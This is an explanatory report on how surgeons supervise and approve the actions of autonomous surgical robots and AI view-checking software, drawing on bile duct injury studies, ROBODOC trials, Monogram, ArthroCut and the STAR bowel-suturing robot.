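*Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 injuries using surgeons' notes, X-rays and 22 unedited videotapes. It attributed 97% of the injuries mainly to misperception and 3% to poor technical skill. In 61% of the injuries, the surgeon deliberately cut the common duct, believing it was the cystic duct, and then removed a piece of it along with the gallbladder.

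The tapes show how this happens. The neck of the gallbladder sticks to the common duct and hides the cystic duct behind it. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common duct seems to run straight into its base, where the cystic duct should be. As the surgeon clears tissue from the common duct, it begins to move with the gallbladder and looks even more like the cystic duct.

After the cut, surgeons tended to explain away signs of a mistake, for example by taking a second duct for an unusual "accessory" duct. Way and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against a judgement already made. In 75% of the operations, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised 64 of the injuries during the operation but only 15 early enough to limit the damage.

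The 97% figure deserves some caution. Way and colleagues counted a case as misperception if the surgeon had cut one duct believing it was another, or had injured an unseen duct believing it was a safe distance away. This definition is so broad that few cases could be attributed to any other cause. The researchers also knew how each operation had ended, which makes clues on a tape easier to spot. A surgeon who cuts before exposing the anatomy has arguably made an error of judgement as well as of perception. On the tapes of the most common injury, surgeons had never opened the natural layer between the gallbladder and the common duct, so they had probably not met the conditions of the critical view.

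The central finding does not depend on the exact percentage. *Mechanisms of major biliary injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Davidoff, Pappas and colleagues, 1992) reported the same mistake in eight of twelve injuries, when the operation was still new.

### When the reviewer sees the same picture

A surgeon who mistakes another structure for the cystic duct will sincerely answer yes when asked whether it is the cystic duct. A second person watching the same screen would see the same misleading view and would probably approve the same cut. Adding an approval button to SRT-H, an experimental robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct without asking, would not by itself solve this problem.

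A cholangiogram can also help, but surgeons can misread it. The surgeon injects dye into the duct and takes an X-ray, which should show the branches leading into the liver. In the operations that Way and colleagues studied, surgeons took 60 routine cholangiograms, 43 of which showed the injury. The surgeons read only nine of the 43 correctly. In 28 cases they overlooked missing branches or a narrowed duct, and in the other six they accepted as normal an X-ray taken with the tube in the wrong duct.

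Surgeons did far better when they already suspected an injury, and found it on 17 of 18 cholangiograms. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because something had already gone visibly wrong in those operations. The patients had also been referred to specialists, so the series probably misses many cases in which a routine X-ray revealed the mistake early and the surgeon dealt with it locally. But the gap between nine in 43 and 17 in 18 is large enough to suggest that whether a surgeon is looking for reassurance or for an injury matters as much as the image.

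A correct reading can also come too late. In two of the nine cases that surgeons read correctly, nothing had made them wait for the film, and they had already divided the common duct before it was developed.

The SAGES ratings suggest that a second viewer can still be useful. The experts watched the same images as the operating surgeons, yet found the view inadequate in nearly three-quarters of the videos. They were judging whether the surgeon had exposed enough anatomy to tell the ducts apart, which is easier to judge on a screen than which duct is which. A robot would probably get more useful answers by asking its supervisor to confirm each of the three conditions than by asking for permission to cut.

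### Software that judges the view

Several groups are training software to make this judgement. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes the critical view as the most active area for testing AI that measures surgical quality. Many systems first outline the anatomy and then judge the three conditions. *Deep learning approaches to surgical video segmentation and object detection* (2025), a review, describes a 2022 system that used one neural network to draw the outlines and a second, smaller one to judge the conditions. Outlining is difficult because some of the most important structures, such as the hepatocystic triangle, are small and rarely visible. *CasCVS-Net* therefore finds roughly where each structure is in one stage and traces its shape in a later one.

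Developers usually report mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the software ranks images that meet a condition above images that don't. Xiang and colleagues report that the best entries in a public contest on the SAGES videos scored 0.69. Their own system scored 0.57 on the videos used for development. A surgeon can't use these scores to decide whether to clip, so Xiang's team tested what happens when the software has to give an answer.

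Every second, their system estimates the probability that the surgeon has met each of the three conditions, then multiplies the probabilities. If the product stays above a threshold for three seconds, the system confirms the view. Otherwise it prompts the surgeon to keep checking. They first set the threshold in the usual way, so that the system would wrongly confirm about 10% of inadequate videos. They also tried a stricter threshold, meant to keep false confirmations below 10% even among "disputed" videos, which one of the three experts had passed but the other two had not. They fixed both thresholds before downloading the expert ratings for 300 test videos, 62 of which showed an adequate view.

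| Result on 300 test videos | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Videos confirmed | 54 | 15 |
| Of these, wrongly confirmed | 25 | 7 |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed, out of 39 | 8 | 2 |
| Adequate videos confirmed, and not too early, out of 62 | 22 | 6 |

Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong at either threshold. A confirmation raises the chance that the view is adequate from 21% to a little over 50%, which is far too low to justify a permanent cut. The stricter threshold mainly makes the system confirm less often. The system would prompt surgeons to keep checking in 285 of 300 operations, including most of those with a good view, and they might soon stop paying attention. The sample of disputed videos is also small. With two errors in 39, the true error rate could be as high as 15%.

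With the usual threshold, the system wrongly confirmed 21% of disputed videos but only 9% of the clearly inadequate ones. The reason is partly arithmetic. Disputed cases made up 27% of the inadequate development videos, so the average error rate is 0.27 times the disputed rate plus 0.73 times the clear rate. If the average stays at 10% while better software cuts the clear rate from 6% to 3%, the disputed rate must rise from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about how experts vote, that more accurate software will concentrate its errors in this way. Their experiments support the prediction only loosely. It held, with wide uncertainty, across 11 versions of the software on the development videos, but on the test videos the less accurate of two versions made more of these errors, 12 against 8.

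A disputed video is not necessarily a dangerous one, and a confirmation from the software may only match the judgment of the more lenient expert. Xiang and colleagues respond that a confirmation should survive review by an independent panel. In their statistical model, however, a majority of the wider pool of experts would reject only 56% of the disputed videos that a system of this accuracy confirms. The rest are closer to real differences of opinion. The eight disputed videos that their system wrongly confirmed are more concerning, because five of them failed the condition most directly related to cutting the wrong duct, which is that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

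Stricter guarantees would need many more videos. To certify an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence, a developer needs at least 22 disputed videos with no false confirmations, because a system with a true error rate of 10% would have less than a 10% chance of making none. Certifying a rate below 1% would take at least 230, compared with the 135 in the SAGES development set.

Experts rate these videos from the same camera images the surgeon saw, a limitation that more videos of the same kind would not fix. No public dataset of these videos records which patients were later found to have an injured duct. Software trained on such ratings can learn to notice when a surgeon is about to clip too early, but where the anatomy misleads the experts as well as the surgeon, the software will learn the experts' mistake.

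## Robots that cut bone, prostate or skin after the surgeon approves a plan

Several robots in clinical use cut or puncture a patient after a surgeon has approved a plan once. A scanner or camera first records the anatomy. Software builds a model from the images, and the surgeon edits a plan on that model and accepts it. The surgical team then registers the robot by working out where the patient's body lies in the robot's coordinates. After registration, the robot cuts while the surgeon watches and can stop it.

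Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues (2008), in *Surgical and Interventional Robotics*, call this pattern surgical CAD/CAM, after the factory practice of designing a part on a computer and passing the design to a machine that makes it. Their version ends with a check of the result, like a factory's quality control. A factory can scrap a badly cut part and make another, but with a patient, most of the checking has to come before the cut.

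### What the surgeon approves before ROBODOC mills a hip

In a hip replacement, the surgeon fits a metal stem into the hollow of the thigh bone (femur). A cementless stem holds because bone grows into its surface, so the cavity has to fit it closely. Surgeons working by hand drive a rasp into the bone with a mallet and rely on feel, according to the slides *ROBODOC® System for Total Hip and Knee Replacement*. The ROBODOC robot, later renamed TSolution One, mills the cavity instead. The slides list about 50 installed robots and more than 10,000 hip replacements.

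The surgeon plans the operation on a workstation called ORTHODOC. Its inputs are a CT scan of the femur and a set of implant models (Jung, 2016, *ROBODOC® System*). The surgeon picks an implant and positions it in a three-dimensional image of the bone. Staff carry the finished plan to the robot on a tape or CD. The specification requires the cavity for the implant to lie less than 1.0 mm from its planned position and allows its width to differ from the ideal by up to 0.4 mm.

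The surgeon therefore approves where the implant will sit and leaves the individual passes of the cutter to the machine. This division is sensible because a surgeon can judge the position of a stem far better than a long list of cutter movements. But the plan shows only the bone and the metal implant, not the muscles and tendons around the joint, which mattered a great deal in the randomised trial.

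### How registration error turns a correct plan into a wrong cut

The plan describes points in the CT scan, and the robot needs the same points in its own workspace. For a rigid object, one rotation and one shift convert between the two:

robot position = R × scan position + p

Here R is the rotation and p is the shift. If either is wrong, the robot mills a correctly shaped cavity in the wrong part of the bone.

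ROBODOC originally used metal pins to match the CT scan to the patient's femur. A surgeon screwed the pins into the bone in a separate operation before the scan, where they showed up clearly. During the hip replacement, the surgeon guided the robot's probe to touch each pin, and the software calculated the rotation and shift that best matched the pin positions in the scan to those measured by the probe.

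The pins had to be far apart for this to work well. Suppose the robot locates one pin correctly and the other half a millimetre to one side. If the pins are 50 mm apart, the resulting tilt puts the plan off by 1.5 mm at a point 150 mm from the first pin. If they are 300 mm apart, the error at that point is only 0.25 mm. A pin near the knee provides the longer spacing, but the slides list the extra operation and knee pain in many patients among the method's drawbacks.

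Surgeons first registered a hip without pins in March 1998. The surgeon touches many points on the exposed bone with a probe, and the software fits these points to the bone's surface in the CT scan. A common method starts from a rough guess of the bone's position, matches each point to the nearest part of the surface, recalculates the position and repeats. Kazanzides and colleagues warn that a poor first guess can make this method settle on the wrong position. ROBODOC's software checks that the points are well spread out, and the surgeon then verifies the result. The knee version of TSolution One also registers without pins, according to Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application*.

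The surgeon's verification of the fit is in effect a second approval, and it is harder to judge than the plan. Engineers distinguish the error at the points used for the fit from the error at a target that wasn't used, because the first can be small while the second is large. A good match at the pins or the probed surface is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy at the deep end of the cavity, which the surgeon can't touch before the robot has cut it.

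Even a good registration is valid only while the bone stays still. *Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA* (Rhyu, Chun and colleagues, 2012) reports an operation on a 73-year-old woman in which planning, calibration, registration and verification went without a problem. Near the end of the milling, the surgeons noticed that the sound had changed, stopped the robot and found that it had cut a hole about 1.5 by 8 cm through the outer side of the femur.

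The robot had a bone-motion monitor attached to the femur that should halt the cutting if the bone shifts. The surgeons found that they had attached it less than 5 mm from the clamp holding the bone, where the bone hardly moves even when its far end swings widely. To test this explanation, they clamped a model femur in the same way and raised its far end until the robot stopped. With the monitor 1 cm from the clamp, the far end moved 45.3 mm before the robot stopped. At 5 cm it moved 15.7 mm and at 6 cm 16.7 mm, so extra distance no longer helped. They concluded that the monitor needs to be at least 5 cm from the clamp to catch a movement of more than 2 mm at the tip of the implant.

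Each test was run only three times on one model, and the results cannot prove that a slipping bone caused the hole. But the manufacturer's technical guide did not mention the issue, so a surgeon could follow the guide and still leave the robot almost unable to detect movement. None of the approvals before the cut would have revealed this.

### What makes the machine halt

A surgeon who used ROBODOC set its main safety requirements. The robot must never run away, never push too hard and never cut outside a set region, and the surgeon must be in charge at all times. Jung lists the features that engineers built to meet them:

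- A force sensor has two limits. At 1.5 kilograms-force, about 15 newtons, the robot stops moving and the cutter turns off. At twice that force, the arm and the cutter both lose power.
- During cutting, the software checks that the tip of the cutter is inside a safety volume, with a 3 mm margin. Engineers derived this volume from the shape of the implant and kept it separate from the file of cutting paths, so an error in that file should not corrupt both.
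- Two sensors on each joint measure its position, and the control system can turn off the arm if they disagree.
- The surgeon holds a control with five buttons, including an emergency pause and stop.

The safety volume protects against a cutter that strays from its path. It probably gives much less protection against a bad registration, because the same registration determines where both the path and the volume sit in the patient. If the registration is 5 mm off, both move by 5 mm and the cutter stays inside the volume.

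Stopping also takes distance. Kazanzides and colleagues work through a fault in which a motor runs at full power and the software cuts the power once the position error passes a threshold. The furthest the joint can then travel from where it should be is:

maximum error = threshold + top speed × time between checks + distance travelled after power-off

In a hypothetical example, a robot joint with an error threshold of 1 mm, a top speed of 100 mm per second, a check every hundredth of a second and 1 mm of coasting ends up 3 mm out of place. Errors of several millimetres are reportedly not uncommon in real robots, and only some operations can tolerate them. Engineers therefore made ROBODOC slow and weak to give staff time to stop it before it does harm.

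A backup part can also fail without anyone noticing. ROBODOC's cutter runs on compressed air, and a valve stuck open could start it while the surgeon was changing the bit. If the designers added a second valve in series and one of the two stuck open, the cutter would still turn on and off normally, so nobody would know that the backup was gone. They instead displayed an instruction telling the surgeon to disconnect the air supply before changing the bit, which is cheap and effective if the surgeon does it every time.

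### What happens to a half-milled bone

A robot milling a femur can be stopped partway through fairly safely. The bone keeps its shape while the team works out what went wrong, and the robot has removed only bone that the surgeon planned to remove. The pause keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer with an open wound, but it does not cause the kind of damage that a gripper causes when it is paused with its jaws closed on bowel.

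Dungy and Netravali describe a series by Schulz and colleagues of 97 ROBODOC hip replacements performed between 1997 and 2002, with nine technical complications. In five of these, the bone-motion monitor paused the cutting, the team registered the bone again and the operation took slightly longer. Dungy and Netravali say the robot was working as designed when it paused. They have an interest in saying so, since Dungy is a paid consultant to Think Surgical, the maker of TSolution One, and Netravali works there. Their description still seems right, because pausing to register the bone again is much better for the patient than cutting a hole in the femur.

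The other four complications were physical damage. Two patients had cracks in the shaft of the femur that needed wire, the milling tool damaged the rim of one patient's hip socket, and the robot milled a defect into the bony prominence at the top of another patient's femur.

The knee version of TSolution One makes it easier to recover from a pause. The team sets two markers and uses them to restore the registration after the bone has moved. If the robot cannot continue, the surgeon finishes the cavity by hand. If the robot has cut too much, the bone needs repair. Rhyu and colleagues filled the hole with bone from the patient's removed femoral head, wired it in place and used a longer stem. The repair worked, but the operation was bigger than planned.

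### The randomised hip trial

In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or to manual surgery with the same type of implant and followed them for two years.

| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Converted to manual surgery because the system failed | 13 (18%) | – |
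| Mean length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Mean difference in leg length afterwards | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Mean sideways tilt of the stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocations | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Revisions for dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

As its designers had promised, the robot placed the stem straighter and left the patients' legs closer to equal in length. Its patients scored slightly better on standard measures of pain and function at some of the earlier checks, but the groups no longer differed at two years. The new hip had dislocated in 18% of the robot's patients, compared with 4% of the others.

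Honl and colleagues blame muscle damage for the dislocations. In every revision operation, surgeons found a ruptured tendon in the gluteus medius, a muscle that holds the pelvis level during walking. This explanation is plausible, but surgeons see the tendon only when they operate again, so the trial cannot show how many of the other patients had the same injury.

The comparison also leaves out the 13 patients whose operations the surgeons converted, although patients in a randomised trial are usually counted in the group they were assigned to. If all 13 are put back and none of them had a dislocation, the robot's rate falls to 15%, which is still about four times the manual rate. Leaving them out therefore makes the robot look a little worse on dislocations but doesn't change the conclusion. It also makes it easy to overlook that the robot failed in nearly one operation in five, which is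 a poor result.

The trial's main lesson about plan approval is that it does not protect tissue the plan leaves out. The surgeons approved a position for the stem, and the robot achieved it more accurately than a human hand could, but the plan did not include the tendon. The force limits probably did little to protect the tendon either, because a cutter meets less resistance in soft tissue than in bone. The surgeon could have pressed stop, but would have had to notice the damage as it happened, with the robot's tool in the way.

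Other ROBODOC studies favored the robot. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review, reports that Nishihara and colleagues recorded five femur fractures during surgery in their hand-rasped group, a statistically significant difference from the robotic group. *Evidence for robots* describes a trial of 75 hips in which severe embolic events, when material from the operation travels through the bloodstream, were less common with ROBODOC. Milling the bone seems to avoid some of the dangers of hammering a rasp into it.

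*Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, a later analysis of randomised trials, includes five that compared robotic with manual hip replacement in 541 patients. It found no significant difference in revisions, but this result depends heavily on Honl's trial. Of the 13 revisions after robotic surgery, five were for dislocation and three for a severe limp. These eight very likely come from Honl's trial, which had the same number for the same reasons. No patient in the manual groups needed a revision for either reason. With so few revisions, the lack of a significant difference mainly means that the trials were too small to establish whether revision rates differ.

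### A newer robot that saws without a hand on the tool

Monogram Technologies has built a knee robot, mBôs, that cuts with a saw. MedTech Dive reports that in July 2025, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, the company completed what it called the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient. The operation was part of a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. The robot uses CT scans to help plan the cuts and sets boundaries to protect the soft tissue around the joint, according to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*. Accounting for soft tissue addresses, in principle, the gap that the ROBODOC trial exposed.

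A foot pedal operates the cutting. If the saw runs only while the surgeon presses the pedal, lifting the foot would stop the cut, whereas ROBODOC continues unless the surgeon stops it.

A trial of 102 operations can detect common problems but will miss rare ones. If a serious complication occurred in none of the 102, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Three months of follow-up is also short, given that Honl and colleagues followed their patients for two years and saw early differences disappear.

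Zimmer Biomet, a large implant maker, agreed to buy Monogram in 2025. Zimmer Biomet (2026) said in February that the autonomous version was still in clinical trials, while a semi-autonomous one already had US clearance. ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet adds to string of enabling technology deals* puts the planned launch in late 2027 or early 2028. In November, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a product category called "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", in which a machine acts on the surgeon's behalf while the surgeon stays "in command and control". None of the category's four criteria specifies whether the surgeon approves a whole plan, approves each cut or can only stop the machine, although safety depends largely on this.

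### Tools that only block the surgeon at a boundary

The stopping-distance calculation led some engineers to give up on robots that drive the cutter themselves. Kazanzides and colleagues describe it as a main reason researchers developed passive robots, which guide a tool that the surgeon moves. Mako and other hand-guided robots in current use have motors, but they also guide a tool that the surgeon moves.

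The surgeon in effect approves each millimetre of the cut by continuing to push, and can steer around a tendon that is not in the plan. The surgeon also feels some of the tissue's resistance.

Like ROBODOC's path, the boundary comes from a plan and a registration, so if the registration is wrong, the arm will block the tool in the wrong place and allow it to cut where it shouldn't. A surgeon who trusts the boundary may push up to it without checking closely. Hand guidance protects best against errors that the surgeon can see or feel during the cut, and less well against an angle that is off by two degrees.

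Results from newer hip robots are better than ROBODOC's, but they don't isolate the effect of hand guidance. *Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review, reports that complication rates with semi-active robots, which include hand-guided ones, are low and comparable with those of manual surgery. It notes that some pooled studies also include first-generation machines. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* highlights an analysis by Howell and colleagues of more than 16,000 matched patients, in which 0.09% of the robotic group returned to hospital with a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of the manual group. Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups' patients, surgeons and hospitals. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, however, 93% of the delegates agreed that robotic assistance does not significantly reduce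 dislocations.

THINK Surgical, which makes TSolution One, has moved towards hand-held tools. In October 2026, it and Zimmer Biomet extended an agreement to distribute TMINI, a wireless hand-held knee robot (Zimmer Biomet and THINK Surgical, 2026). According to Lee and colleagues, TMINI follows a plan based on a CT scan and automatically compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand.

### When the tissue moves after approval

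One rotation and one shift fully describe a bone's movement, so the team can find its new position, and the approved plan becomes valid again. Engineers have patented two ways to handle this movement. Glassman, Hanson and Kazanzides describe a strain gauge that detects when the bone slips, along with safety features that suspend the tool's motion. *Bone motion tracking system* proposes following the bone and updating the registration while the robot cuts. In both cases, the surgeon has no reason to reconsider the plan, because the implant still belongs in the same place in the bone.

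Soft tissue stretches, swells and folds, and each part moves differently, so no single rotation and shift can realign the plan with the tissue. Software can try to estimate the new shape, but a plan stretched to fit it is arguably a new plan that the surgeon has never seen.

AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate, cuts soft tissue to an approved plan. The surgeon draws the treatment map using ultrasound and the view through a cystoscope, a camera passed up the urethra. Because these images are taken during the operation, the tissue has less time to move than it would after a CT scan from an earlier day. If the prostate still shifts after the surgeon accepts the map, the surgeon has to see the shift and stop the jet. The surgeon can remove tissue that the jet has left behind but cannot put back tissue that it has taken, so a cautious surgeon can draw the map a little small. The same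 applies to milling bone.

The ARTAS robot, which harvests hair for transplants, works in far smaller steps. It uses camera images to find follicular units, the small natural groups in which hair grows, and lines up its tool at the best angle for each. It also adjusts when the patient moves, so it handles moving tissue better than ROBODOC. The company attributes some of these abilities to machine learning, though Lee and colleagues found no mention of it in the robot's FDA summary documents.

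A bad puncture by ARTAS destroys one small group of hairs and leaves a tiny wound. Asking the surgeon to approve every puncture would take a long time and prevent very little harm. The surgeon can inspect the first few grafts and stop the robot if they are damaged, with almost nothing lost. A surgeon using ROBODOC can't test it this way, because it cuts one cavity in one femur. The danger with ARTAS is a repeated error, such as a slightly wrong angle used hundreds of times, so the supervisor needs to watch the failure rate more than any individual puncture.

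### Learning to cut bone from recorded operations

ROBODOC stops if the bone moves. A team mostly from Tsinghua University is trying to build a robot that continuously takes account of images captured during the cut. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a large vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, on recordings of 21 knee replacements. The recordings combine 23,205 pairs of colour and depth images with the tracked positions of the bones and tool, the robot's movements and the patients' scans.

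The model outputs short text commands to move, align or cut. A separate set of rules blocks invalid commands, such as a cut before a valid alignment. This helps keep the steps in the right order, but it doesn't ensure that the alignment is correct for the patient.

Lu and colleagues tested the system seven times on an artificial knee. Each test involved the six flat cuts that a knee implant needs. A cut succeeded if it deviated from the planned surface by no more than 1.5 mm on average. Four cuts succeeded in all seven tests. The cut across the top of the shin bone and one of the angled cuts at the end of the femur succeeded in only four tests.

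The reported 86% success rate is the average over the six types of cut, but a patient needs all six to succeed. At most four of the seven knees can have had six successful cuts, and only one did if each failure occurred in a different knee. A cut with a low average deviation can also contain a deep local error. The 1.5 mm figure is looser than ROBODOC's specification of less than 1.0 mm for placement, although the two figures measure different things.

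The live information clearly improved the success rate, which was 12% with only the scans taken before surgery, 68% with only the live images, tracking and robot data, and 86% with both. But the system adapts only its movements, not its goal, since Lu and colleagues judged success by how closely each cut matched the surface planned beforehand. A surgeon could still approve that plan in the usual way. Because the commands are readable text, a surgeon could also approve each cut just before the saw starts, which would add perhaps six short pauses per knee.

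They didn't test such an approval step, and their bench setup had no blood or soft tissue to hide the bone. They also acknowledge that the system is sensitive to sensor drift and to losing sight of the tracking markers. A robot that continuously corrects its position using bad tracking data could move smoothly into the wrong part of the bone, whereas ROBODOC's cruder monitor might at least have stopped the cutting.

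## STAR: a robot that stitches bowel to a plan the surgeon approves

Bowel, unlike bone, changes shape during an operation, so a robot that joins its cut ends can't rely on a plan made beforehand. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, plans its row of stitches during the operation, and a person has to accept the plan before the first stitch. Researchers at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, and Johns Hopkins University tested two versions on live pigs and published the results in 2016 and 2022. They recorded how often a person had to correct the robot and how many minutes planning and supervision took.

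### The 2016 version, in open surgery

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) described the first version of STAR. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, surgeons opened a piglet's abdomen, cut through the small intestine and painted markers on the cut ends with a dye that glows in near-infrared light. They then pressed a button to start the robot. One camera followed the glowing markers. A second, plenoptic camera recorded the directions of incoming light so that software could reconstruct the scene in three dimensions.

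The software planned a single line of stitches from these images. Surgeons had fixed the bowel in place outside the body, so breathing didn't move it. According to Saeidi and colleagues, this version also did not filter noise out of its plan, check for collisions or suggest a new plan, and the operator had to monitor every sub-step. The Children's National press release *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible* gives a more flattering account, in which the algorithm adjusted the plan in real time as the tissue moved. Both accounts can be true if the robot shifted its stitches to follow the markers but never proposed a new layout.

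The first STAR decided where each stitch should go, but a surgeon had to approve each position and adjust it if necessary, The Verge Today reports. Axel Krieger, one of the engineers, said the surgeon could also stop the robot and take over at any time, according to ZME Science.

Reports differ on how much help the robot needed. Strickland wrote in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that the researchers stepped in during about 40% of trials and STAR did the other 60% on its own. Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* instead describes the robot as autonomous for 60% of the experiment. Saeidi and colleagues later reported, more exactly, that 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment. All three figures probably come from the same count of stitches. If each stitch had a 57.8% chance of needing no help, independently of the others, the robot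 would complete a join of 20 stitches unaided about once in 60,000 attempts.

All four pigs survived without complications. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, and the bowel it repaired withstood nearly twice as much pressure before leaking as bowel sewn by hand, according to Scientific American. Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the work, said that a significant leak makes a patient three to ten times more likely to die.

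STAR's fastest operation took 35 minutes, while a surgeon sewing by hand took 8. Children's National replied that joining bowel by keyhole surgery takes 30 to 90 minutes in human patients. That comparison favors the robot, because surgeons had already exposed, cut and marked the bowel that STAR sewed.

STAR only matched the surgeons on misplaced needles. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) reports that the researchers found no significant difference between the methods and concluded that the robot was as dexterous as an expert. But a surgeon was approving and repositioning its stitches, so the result reflects the work of both, and the robot would presumably have done worse alone.

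Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington who was not involved in the study, called it a breakthrough but doubted its clinical value. He told Strickland that humans had placed the markers, and that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds. His point about staplers is still a serious objection, because neither STAR study compared the robot with one.

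### How the 2022 version plans and stitches

The later version works by keyhole surgery. The bowel hangs inside the abdomen from threads passed through the abdominal wall, and it moves as the animal breathes. One robot arm carries the suturing tool and another the cameras. Saeidi and colleagues describe the following sequence:

1. The operator asks for a plan on the screen.
2. A neural network examines how the markers have moved over the past two seconds and judges whether the bowel has paused between breaths.
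3. During the pause, a projector casts a striped pattern on the tissue. A camera records the pattern, and software converts it into a cloud of points that describes the surface. Movement would blur this image.
4. STAR plans two rows of stitches between the markers. One has a stitch every 3 mm. The other adds stitches at the corners, where the geometry makes leaks harder to prevent.
5. The software filters out noise and checks each planned stitch for collisions between the tool and the tissue. If a plan is unusable, STAR makes another.
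6. The operator selects one of the two plans.
7. STAR takes a reference image of the markers and places the first stitch.
8. At the end of the next breath, STAR takes another image of the markers. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm from its place in the reference image, STAR suggests a new plan, which the operator again has to approve. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old plan for the next stitch.

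If a stitch is misplaced or catches only one of the two layers of bowel, the operator shifts the tool slightly on the screen and has the robot repeat the stitch.

To check for collisions, the software places a box the size of the tool over each planned stitch. It divides the number of surface points the tool would hit by the number that would fit properly inside the jaw. If this ratio is above 80%, it warns the operator, who can request a new plan. This limit is lenient. If 100 points fit inside the jaw, the tool could hit 79 others without triggering a warning.

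The robot also has to reach the bowel as it comes to rest, so it calculates when to set off:

start time = n × T − d / v

T is the length of one breath, d is the distance to the stitch and v is the tool's average speed. The robot uses the smallest whole number n that puts the start time in the future. Suppose the animal takes 14 breaths a minute, so T is about 4.3 seconds, and the tool has to travel 30 mm at 5 mm per second, which takes 6 seconds. The robot can't arrive by the end of the first breath, so it waits about 2.6 seconds and arrives at the end of the second.

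It isn't entirely clear what STAR does if the markers have stayed within the limit and the operator does nothing at step 8. Saeidi and colleagues write in one passage that STAR continued to the next stitch, and in another that it displayed a message and the operator could continue with the existing plan. If the robot continues by itself, the operator has approved a plan and can only stop it, whereas if it waits, the operator must approve each stitch. Saeidi and colleagues should have described this step more exactly, because it determines whether the robot keeps stitching when the operator looks away.

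### Why the threshold is 3 mm, and which errors it misses

Beyond 3 mm, which is more than half the width of the tool's jaw, a tool sent to the old position would close on the wrong tissue or miss some of it. In symbols, STAR suggests a new plan after stitch k if, for any marker:

|position after stitch k − position in the reference image| > 3 mm

STAR compares each new image with the reference image taken after the operator chose the plan, not with the image from the previous stitch. This is sensible because small shifts add up. If the bowel moves 1 mm in the same direction after every stitch, consecutive images never differ by more than 1 mm, but the total shift passes 3 mm after the fourth stitch and triggers the suggestion.

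The rule depends on the breathing detector. In the tests on artificial bowel, the simulated breathing had an amplitude of 3 mm, as large as the threshold, so an image taken at the wrong moment could make a stationary bowel seem to have shifted, or hide a real shift.

The threshold is also rather large for this task. STAR aimed to place each stitch 3 mm from the cut edge. If the tissue moved 2.9 mm away from the tool, STAR would keep the old plan, but the stitch would be only 0.1 mm from the edge and would probably tear out. The markers are at the corners of the tissue, so the middle of a wall could bulge or sag while they hardly moved.

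The comparison detects movement of the tissue but not errors in the position of the tool. When operators corrected a stitch on artificial bowel, they moved the tool by 3.1 mm on average and by 6.0 mm at most. In live pigs, the average was 3.9 mm and the maximum was 8.2 mm. Both averages are larger than the shift that triggers a new plan. Saeidi and colleagues attribute some corrections to positioning errors and, in the pigs, to a tool that bent where it entered the abdomen. STAR had no rule for such errors, so a person had to notice them.

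### Comparison with surgeons on artificial bowel

Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with four surgeons from two Washington hospitals. Each surgeon joined one artificial bowel with ordinary keyhole instruments and another with a da Vinci robot. Two surgeons started with the keyhole instruments and two with the robot. A moving platform imitated breathing, and the researchers deformed the bowel three times during each join by loosening and tightening the threads that held it. They told the surgeons to stitch as they would in a human patient. Standard deviations are in brackets.

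| | Keyhole surgery by hand | da Vinci | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Stitches | 111 | 139 | 118 |
| Corrections per stitch | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Time per join, minutes | 51.1 (32.7) | 32.0 (9.0) | 55.4 (2.9) |
| Distance between stitches, mm | 2.28 (1.04) | 1.58 (0.65) | 3.05 (0.80) |
| Variation in distance, relative to the mean | 45% | 41% | 26% |
| Distance from the edge, mm | 2.02 (1.10) | 1.69 (0.55) | 3.05 (0.91) |
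| Variation in distance from the edge, relative to the mean | 54% | 33% | 30% |

STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. Twelve of its 20 corrections were at corners, which were hard to reach with the tool. The surgeons made far more corrections, especially with ordinary keyhole instruments. The researchers counted corrections somewhat differently for each group, using repositioned needles for STAR and needles that went in and came straight out again for the surgeons. The gap between 0.17 and 1.03 corrections per stitch is probably too large for this difference to explain.

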